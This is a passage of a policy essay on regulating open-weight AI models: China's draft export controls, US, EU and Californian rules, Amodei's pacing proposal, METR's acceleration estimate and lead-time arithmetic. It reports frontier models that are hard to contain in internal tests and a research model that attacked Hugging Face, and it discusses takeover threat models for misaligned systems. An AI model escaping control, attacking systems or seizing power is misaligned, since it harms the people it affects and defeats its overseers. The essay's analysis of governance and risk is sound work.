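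None of the three tests concerns what a model tries to do, so a licensing office applying them could hold back a large misaligned model only by accident.

### What the draft leaves open

The rules for a restricted model would depend on how foreigners get to use it. The table combines the accounts of Token Runner and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026):

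| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | No export licence |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| The Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, with a simplified procedure available |
| New open-source release | Licence, with a simplified procedure available |
| Installation on other servers abroad | Licence |
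| Technology that is already public | No export licence |

Chinese companies could therefore sell access to their best models worldwide from their own servers without an export licence, but would need one to publish the weights. That gives them a reason to keep the weights on those servers, where they can still restrict, monitor and withdraw the model. The exemption for lightweight versions is harder to reconcile with that control, because a user who has a model on a phone or laptop may be able to copy it.

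The simplified procedure for open-source releases includes automatic licensing. If the ministry grants every such licence, the rule will block no releases and will only give officials a record of them. But Yicai Global reports that these exports "could qualify" for easier treatment, which leaves the ministry room to refuse it. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

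The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final text seems to have appeared by early December. The last revision became final long after its consultation closed. The commerce ministry invited comments on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reported the final version on 15 July, 194 days later. At the same pace, the AI controls would become final in late April 2027.

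Companies already have to register with the ministry before exporting anything on the draft list, a requirement that took effect on 16 October. A state-media account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration is not a licence, and the requirement has not stopped new releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model so far, 19 days after the draft came out.

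### How Beijing came to propose limits

The ministry had been considering controls since at least early July, when Reuters reported that it had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A policy brief by FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes a plan with simple licences for weaker models and closer control and monitoring for stronger ones. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* notes that industry participants reportedly warned that tighter rules could slow innovation and adoption abroad.

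On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi next spoke about keeping AI secure and controllable, and ended by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them, whereas many observers took Xi's support for open source as a decision in favour of open weights.

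Chinese legal scholars were already proposing a way to do that. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would have to file only paperwork for basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and would face export controls. Developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems. That rule would have blocked the release of GLM-5.3 and perhaps of most good programming models.

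The October draft resembles Chen's tiered proposal, except that a frontier model can get a licence automatically, whereas Chen wanted a substantive review. The draft also came sooner than Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted, as they expected Beijing to start restricting releases around late 2028.

### Why Beijing had not acted earlier

Open models had served the government well. They benefited the companies commercially, gave Chinese chipmakers published weights to optimise their hardware for, and gave Beijing something to offer developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to also accept Chinese technical standards.

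In August, Webster weighed four risks that might have outweighed these benefits:

- **Dissent.** Outsiders often expect the Communist Party to fear that open models will help its opponents. Webster doubts it, because Chinese internet users have to verify their identity and the authorities watch the platforms on which anyone could organise.
- **Hacking.** This could change Beijing's mind, but China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers. An attacker also needs skill and computing power as well as a model. A disaster traced to a Chinese model would damage the country's reputation.
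- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A demonstration that a model could help make one might alarm the leadership. Officials could still respond by requiring filtered training data or other safeguards instead of banning publication.
- **Unexpected dangers, including misaligned models.** Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans, who were about six months ahead, would probably meet these first, leaving Beijing time to block a release.

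Eleven days after Webster's article, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, and the government allowed the release. The draft export controls followed seven weeks later, and officials' concerns included AI-written malicious code. This fits Webster's view that hacking could push the government toward restrictions, although the July talks show that the ministry was already moving toward them before GLM-5.3 was released.

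The fourth argument is the weakest for misalignment. A dangerous skill in an American model is a useful warning because Chinese models will probably have it some months later, but a hidden goal is specific to one model. Beijing would also have to hear about the problem. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help if companies detect the incidents and governments pass them on.

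### How American law treats published weights

The United States has taken nearly the opposite approach to publication. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the Chinese draft. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) noted that the rule did not apply to open-source models. *The open weight paradox* explains that it exempted published weights, and that US export law treats information as "published" once it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send such weights to one foreign customer, but not to post them for everybody.

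The rule also covered advanced models that foreigners trained on American-controlled chips, but exempted those with published weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries might therefore turn to open models to escape US control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found in August that nothing had replaced it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic concerned hosted models, and the White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open models too.

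Khawam still sees a role for export controls at the right chokepoints. Besides hosting firms, the likely chokepoints are training chips and weights that are still private. Controls on chips slow development of the next model, and controls on private weights can stop a leak or a sale.

### European and Californian rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates open models more directly. It exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the Chinese one. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test the model against hostile use, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Training DeepSeek's V3-Base took about a third of the threshold, so even R1 probably fell below it, although the Commission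 can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

These duties are useful before release, when a developer can still act on a bad test result. After release, they fit open models poorly, because protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer will rarely hear of an incident on somebody else's machine. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, that could remove the official download from the European market, but it could not delete copies that users had already downloaded.

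California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* lists it among proposals to limit the distribution of open models. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but only of training and of the models and derivatives they controlled. A duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people control. A separate provision would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

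### Future releases and existing copies

Legislators in China, Europe and California can make a company test a model, apply for a licence or keep the weights private, but they have no practical way to retrieve files from everyone who has downloaded them. A state could make possession illegal, but that would probably deter hospitals and banks more than criminals. The Chinese ministries acknowledge this limit by leaving public technology out of their draft.

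Regulators therefore have to make the right decision before a model is published. CNAS warns that officials may misjudge some models because they lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that a model allowed through by a badly set threshold spreads around the world. A regulator can later grant a licence it wrongly refused but can't undo a release it wrongly allowed, which is a reason to lean towards caution when the evidence about a model is unclear.

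One country's law also leaves developers in other countries free to publish. If Beijing stopped all releases, open models' lag would at first grow by roughly 111 days, going by Raschka's figures of 64 days for the best Chinese open model at release and 175 for the best American one. The effect could be larger, because developers elsewhere build on Chinese models and methods, or smaller, if American companies published more to win over Chinese firms' former users. An extra three or four months would be useful for patching software, but open models would still gain each capability eventually.

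### Whether old models become harmless

A supporter of licensing could reply that nobody needs to recall old copies because models go out of date quickly. If governments stop dangerous releases from now on, the models already in circulation will soon be too weak to matter.

Customers abandon old models quickly because better ones are available, but an old model still gives the same answers as before. Whether it stays dangerous depends on the target. GLM-5.3 should become less useful against an up-to-date browser but will stay just as useful against equipment that nobody updates. Biological knowledge may stay dangerous even longer because nobody can patch the human body, although vaccines and better surveillance would help.

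After a ban, people could still improve the last published models through further training, which is how DeepSeek and Z.ai produced R1 and GLM-5.3. The ban would also prolong the use of those models, because until now older open models have mostly been replaced by newer open ones.

The argument works better for misaligned systems trying to gain power. Ngo framed that risk in terms of how capable the misaligned systems are compared with everyone else. A stray copy of a 2026 model would be at a growing disadvantage against defenders with newer models, such as those of 2030, provided that the defenders used them and that the newer models were aligned. The stray copy could still do local damage, but it would be less and less likely to take control of anything important. Stopping future releases may therefore be enough to keep existing open models from contributing to a takeover, but it would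 leave much of the risk of misuse in place.

### The case against restricting release

Limits on publication leave the strongest models with the companies that own them and the governments that can give those companies orders. Lawfare reports that after the June 2026 order cut customers off from Fable 5, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese officials reason similarly. According to Cheung and Wang, even a domestic closed model can be cut off by its supplier, and only having the weights removes that risk for a government user.

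*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Nvidia and Microsoft (2026) carry on their websites, adds that open models increase competition, lower prices and keep customers from being tied to one provider. Both companies would benefit, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing to people who run such models. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

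Safety research would suffer too, because outsiders could no longer study the internals of new models or test whether their safeguards survive further training. Researchers would still have the models that are already public, so the loss would be small at first and would grow as those models became less like the ones in use. Governments could reduce this loss by giving approved researchers access to unpublished weights, though Meta's experience with LLaMA shows that they would have to approve only a few. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a different compromise, in which a developer opens a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports.

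Restriction could also make buyers depend on fewer suppliers, but open models don't remove dependence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* cautions that Europeans who carelessly adopt Chinese open models are exchanging one dependency for another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the models to Huawei's telecoms business, saying that Chinese companies give away the weights and sell what surrounds them. Nobody can take back a copy of Qwen, but a start-up that counts on a better free version every few months would be in trouble if Beijing stopped granting licences.

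*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) argues that an American ban on open-weight models would leave the market to Chinese models, some of them less safe. Its author, Simon Hedlin, wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, so it could insist on safeguards before the weights were released. How much this achieved would depend on whether anyone can build safeguards that survive determined tampering.

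Hedlin's objection is strong against a ban by one country but much weaker against a joint ban. He thinks the two governments could more easily agree on common standards if both had frontier open models, because each would then give up something comparable.

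## The proposal to pace the frontier and whether a lead of months is enough

Governments can also limit how fast companies develop new models, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes such limits for the leading developers, including Anthropic, so that safety work can keep up. If they slow down, the developers behind them, many of whom publish their weights, get a chance to catch up.

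Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause, which halts development. Pacing means choosing the speed of development and slowing down when security and institutions can't cope. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets opponents attack things its supporters don't want.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei wants a law with five elements:

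1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company that has trained a much stronger model waits before using it to improve later ones, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
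5. An agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could stop internal training as well as public releases. Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The request is reasonable, given that his company lost two models to a sudden order in June.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next. Amodei describes a range from routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Companies have used models for the routine jobs for years. He thinks AI can't yet build a successor this way but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow it.

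In September he had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, although an agency can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would rather have the caps. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he doubts that anyone can yet assess risk well enough to avoid contested decisions about which models to block.

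Anthropic has taken two small steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the second step hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would total 84 days. OpenAI published its own essay on the same Monday and disclosed that in September it had paused training its most capable models. It called for shared limits, but Parekh notes that it named no waiting period and no one to enforce the limits.

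The waiting period is a form of constrained deployment, because the company may run the model but not use it for one particular purpose. It therefore works only while the weights stay private.

### What he says about open weights and China

Amodei published *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) in July, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression, a danger that is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights.

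He does want mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, replies that such demands amount to a ban. Whether they do depends on what the tests require. If the tests only measure dangerous abilities, a weak open model will pass. If they also require capable models to have safeguards that survive a hostile user's modifications, few developers could comply using current methods, and Iaso would be right about the strongest open models.

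Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei would protect that lead by restricting China's access to chips, while working with China on safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei backs three bills to protect the lead and considers it long enough to allow reasonable precautions.

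Critics object to Amodei's proposal for different reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks a slowdown would help China, the country Amodei is worried about. People's Daily (2026), in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, attributes the September version of the proposal to business motives. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it is and how long it lasts. These questions are fair because the measured lags of open models range from about two to ten months, depending on the test.

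Lifland's objection is the most serious. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The United States would therefore need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as competition allowed.

### Why the danger may appear first at the frontier

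Amodei's plan focuses on a few companies, and there is a good argument for doing so even if one cares mostly about losing control of AI. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong forum post of 24 November, argues that recursive self-improvement is the biggest current danger and that open models are not about to start it, because they are not intelligent enough and cannot work on their own for long enough. Companies behind the frontier also lack the enormous computing power that AI research requires.

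The author works for a company that serves open models and says so at the top. That interest is a reason to check the argument, which can be made stronger than the post makes it:

1. A system able to escape its developers' control and keep power would have to be extremely capable.
2. The first system with those abilities will most likely be the most capable one in existence.
3. That system will belong to one of a few companies, which will probably use it internally before releasing it.
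4. The same companies have enough chips to run huge numbers of copies, and they are already using AI to speed up their research.
5. By the time an open model reaches the same level, those companies will either have learned to control such systems or have lost control of one.

If this is right, a government with limited time should focus on the leading laboratories. Restricting open models would do little about the first and most dangerous system, because nobody outside its developer could download it.

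The research model that attacked Hugging Face fits the argument, since OpenAI never meant to release it. So does a 24 November Axios report, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. According to Axios, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release their strongest models safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

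Step 5 is the weakest because a company might learn to control its own system with a method that doesn't work on other companies' models, or might keep the method secret. An open model with the same abilities would then still be dangerous when it arrived some months later. The argument shows where the danger is likely to start, but the danger could still appear next in open models.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

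The best evidence on how quickly the leaders are advancing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

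METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

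The estimate has serious limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. It also had to accept Anthropic's redaction of most of the evidence it found most informative, which Anthropic said could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. A law giving evaluators employee-like access would fix the problem of restricted access to unreleased models, but the public might still be unable to check the conclusions.

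Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its earlier rate and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

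The LessWrong author cites METR's assessment as evidence that the gap between internal and open models is probably widening. However, METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the assessment supports this only if open developers have not sped up as much. How much the gap grows depends heavily on how much they have. Suppose, for example, that open developers are behind by four months of progress at the old pace. If they keep to that pace for a year while the leaders move twice as fast, open developers make 12 months of progress and the leaders make 24, so the gap grows from 4 months to 16. If half of the leaders' extra speed spreads to open developers, they make 18 months of progress and the gap grows only to 10.

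The measured lags showed no clear trend through 2026, which suggests that much of the speed spreads to the developers who are behind. But those measurements cover only released models, and the gap could be widening among models that outsiders cannot test.

### What a wait does to the lead

Waiting uses up some of the lead. The cost depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders. Let L be the lag in months, W the length of the wait, and f the share of followers' progress that depends on the leaders, for example because followers distill the leaders' models or copy their methods. If the leaders stand still for W months, the followers lose that share of their usual progress and gain W(1 − f) months on them. The lag afterwards is

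L − W(1 − f).

The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They use waits of three months, close to the 90 days in Amodei's proposal.

| Lag at the start | Number of waits | Lag afterwards if f = 0 | Lag afterwards if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| 4 months | 2 | followers lead by 2 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 1 | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| 7 months | 2 | 1 month | 4 months |

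The leaders stay ahead in every case if they wait once. Waiting a second time is risky if they start with a lead of only four months and the followers don't depend on them.

The formula overstates how much Amodei's waiting period would shrink the leaders' lead, because they could continue research with their older models. When Lifland's group modelled a 60-to-90-day wait for every new model, starting in January 2027, it delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months. With W = 2, the formula gives a four-month lead shrinking to two months at f = 0 and to three at f = 0.5. The same wait delayed the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which at f = 0 would use up most or all of a four-month lead. These estimates are highly uncertain.

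Anthropic's own steps delay it much less. Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial, but in Lifland's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this postponement. Continuing the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying the automation of AI research by about two weeks.

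Nobody seems to have measured f. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect it to be above zero, because slower American companies would have weaker models for Chinese companies to distill and worse algorithms for them to steal. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic has said Chinese rivals are closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. If Anthropic is right, f is high and waiting would use up fairly little of the American lead, so its critics can cite its complaint in favour of a longer wait.

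A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post suspects that American companies have since made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. If so, the lag would grow, which would let the leaders wait longer. But followers who can no longer copy the leaders have to make progress independently, so f would fall, and they would keep more of their speed while the leaders waited.

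The formula also shows how far a lead of months falls short of the years that Lifland wants. For leaders to stand still for two years without being overtaken, f would have to be at least about 0.71 (1 − 7/24) with a seven-month lag, or 0.83 with a four-month lag. Followers could then make little progress without the leaders. If they can make more, a slowdown of years requires their cooperation or another way to slow them, such as limits on chips.

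Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes to slow the race by the opposite route, a law forcing companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. The law might well do so, since a company that can't charge for exclusive access earns less to spend on its next model. But the lag for every released model would fall to zero. Because Gold exempts internal and research models, companies would also have a strong reason to keep their best models in-house, where the LessWrong author thinks the main danger lies.

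### A fixed level of capability or a relative one

Whether a lead of months is enough also depends on what makes a model dangerous. One view is that a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. If it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it remains dangerous even when newer models are far better. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that people in 2035 will easily get around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, and that its biological abilities will be just as deadly then. An open-weight model with the same abilities might arrive much sooner, possibly within a year. On this view, a steady lead only postpones the danger, and a law must eventually apply to everyone who can reach that level of capability.

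The best reply is that the level moves as defences improve, though that happens much faster for a browser than for biology.

The other view, which Ngo's framing supports, is that a model's danger depends on whether it is ahead of others, because a misaligned system that is behind would have to overcome people with better AI to gain power. The LessWrong post's argument also depends on who is ahead. OpenAI's essay proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If open models always trail the frontier, they may become far more capable than they are today without ever being able to take over.

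A supporter of the first view can answer that a misaligned open model might do enormous damage even if it couldn't take over a country. Taking and keeping control is very hard when others have stronger systems, but causing a pandemic or shutting down a power grid may be much easier.

Open models can also catch up. If the leading developers stopped entirely, as the LessWrong author wants, followers who didn't depend on them would close a four-month lag in four months and would then be at the frontier themselves, so the ban would have to cover them too. As the author's point about computing power suggests, a shortage of chips might keep followers from going much further.

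The fixed view therefore fits misuse better, and the relative view fits takeover. Amodei's fifth element uses fixed thresholds, but it would mainly restrain the companies that reach them first. Foreign developers would pass the same thresholds some months later without needing permission from his proposed agency.

### Whether stronger systems can defend against weaker ones

Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that is built carelessly or used maliciously, which would include stray copies of open models. His waiting period of 60 to 90 days bars a new model only from capabilities research, so defenders could use the model during that time to find and fix flaws, as Project Glasswing's partners did with Mythos Preview.

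Some recent evidence comes from hacking. In October 2026 a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks this was when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But his best guess was that more people and money were going into patching, and he took reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system was working. His judgement is an early one, made while the disclosures were still coming in, and it covers only software.

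Defenders also need access to the better model and people to act on what it finds, as Project Glasswing showed. If companies keep their strongest models in-house as too dangerous to release, a hospital must protect itself with a weaker model, perhaps only slightly better than the ones its attackers can download.

The hope also requires the stronger systems to be aligned well enough to trust with defense. The evidence that danger appears first at the frontier counts against this. If Axios' account is accurate and the companies struggle to control their strongest models, those models are not yet suitable for defense. Defenders might have to use older or weaker models that they can trust, and their advantage over open models could then be only a few months or none at all.
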